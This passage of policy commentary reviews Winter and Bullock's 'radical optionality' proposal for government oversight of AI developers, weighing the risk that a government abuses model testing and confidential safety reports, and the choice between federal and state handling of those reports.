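People who prefer many overseers object that a capable agency will not stop at observing. Winter and Bullock share this concern and leave expanded emergency powers out of their plan because a government could abuse them to concentrate power. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an illustration. They also think that getting good at testing models is unlikely to make a government much more dangerous to its citizens. This is more convincing for tests than for confidential reports, from which a hostile administration could learn where each developer was most exposed. Their main safeguard is oversight by Congress and the White House, which would be little help if the White House were the source of the abuse.

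Radical optionality sets out first steps that most supporters of either approach could accept. It postpones the decision about who may block a model and leaves open whether a company that cooperates can still be sued, although Winter and Bullock want legislatures to reform tort law soon. Those decisions affect how useful the new information is, because Winter and Bullock would send the most sensitive reports to a federal office, having concluded that states generally can't handle them securely. Unless Congress also requires that office to tell state attorneys general when a developer has broken its own safety plan, the reports may never help anyone outside the office.
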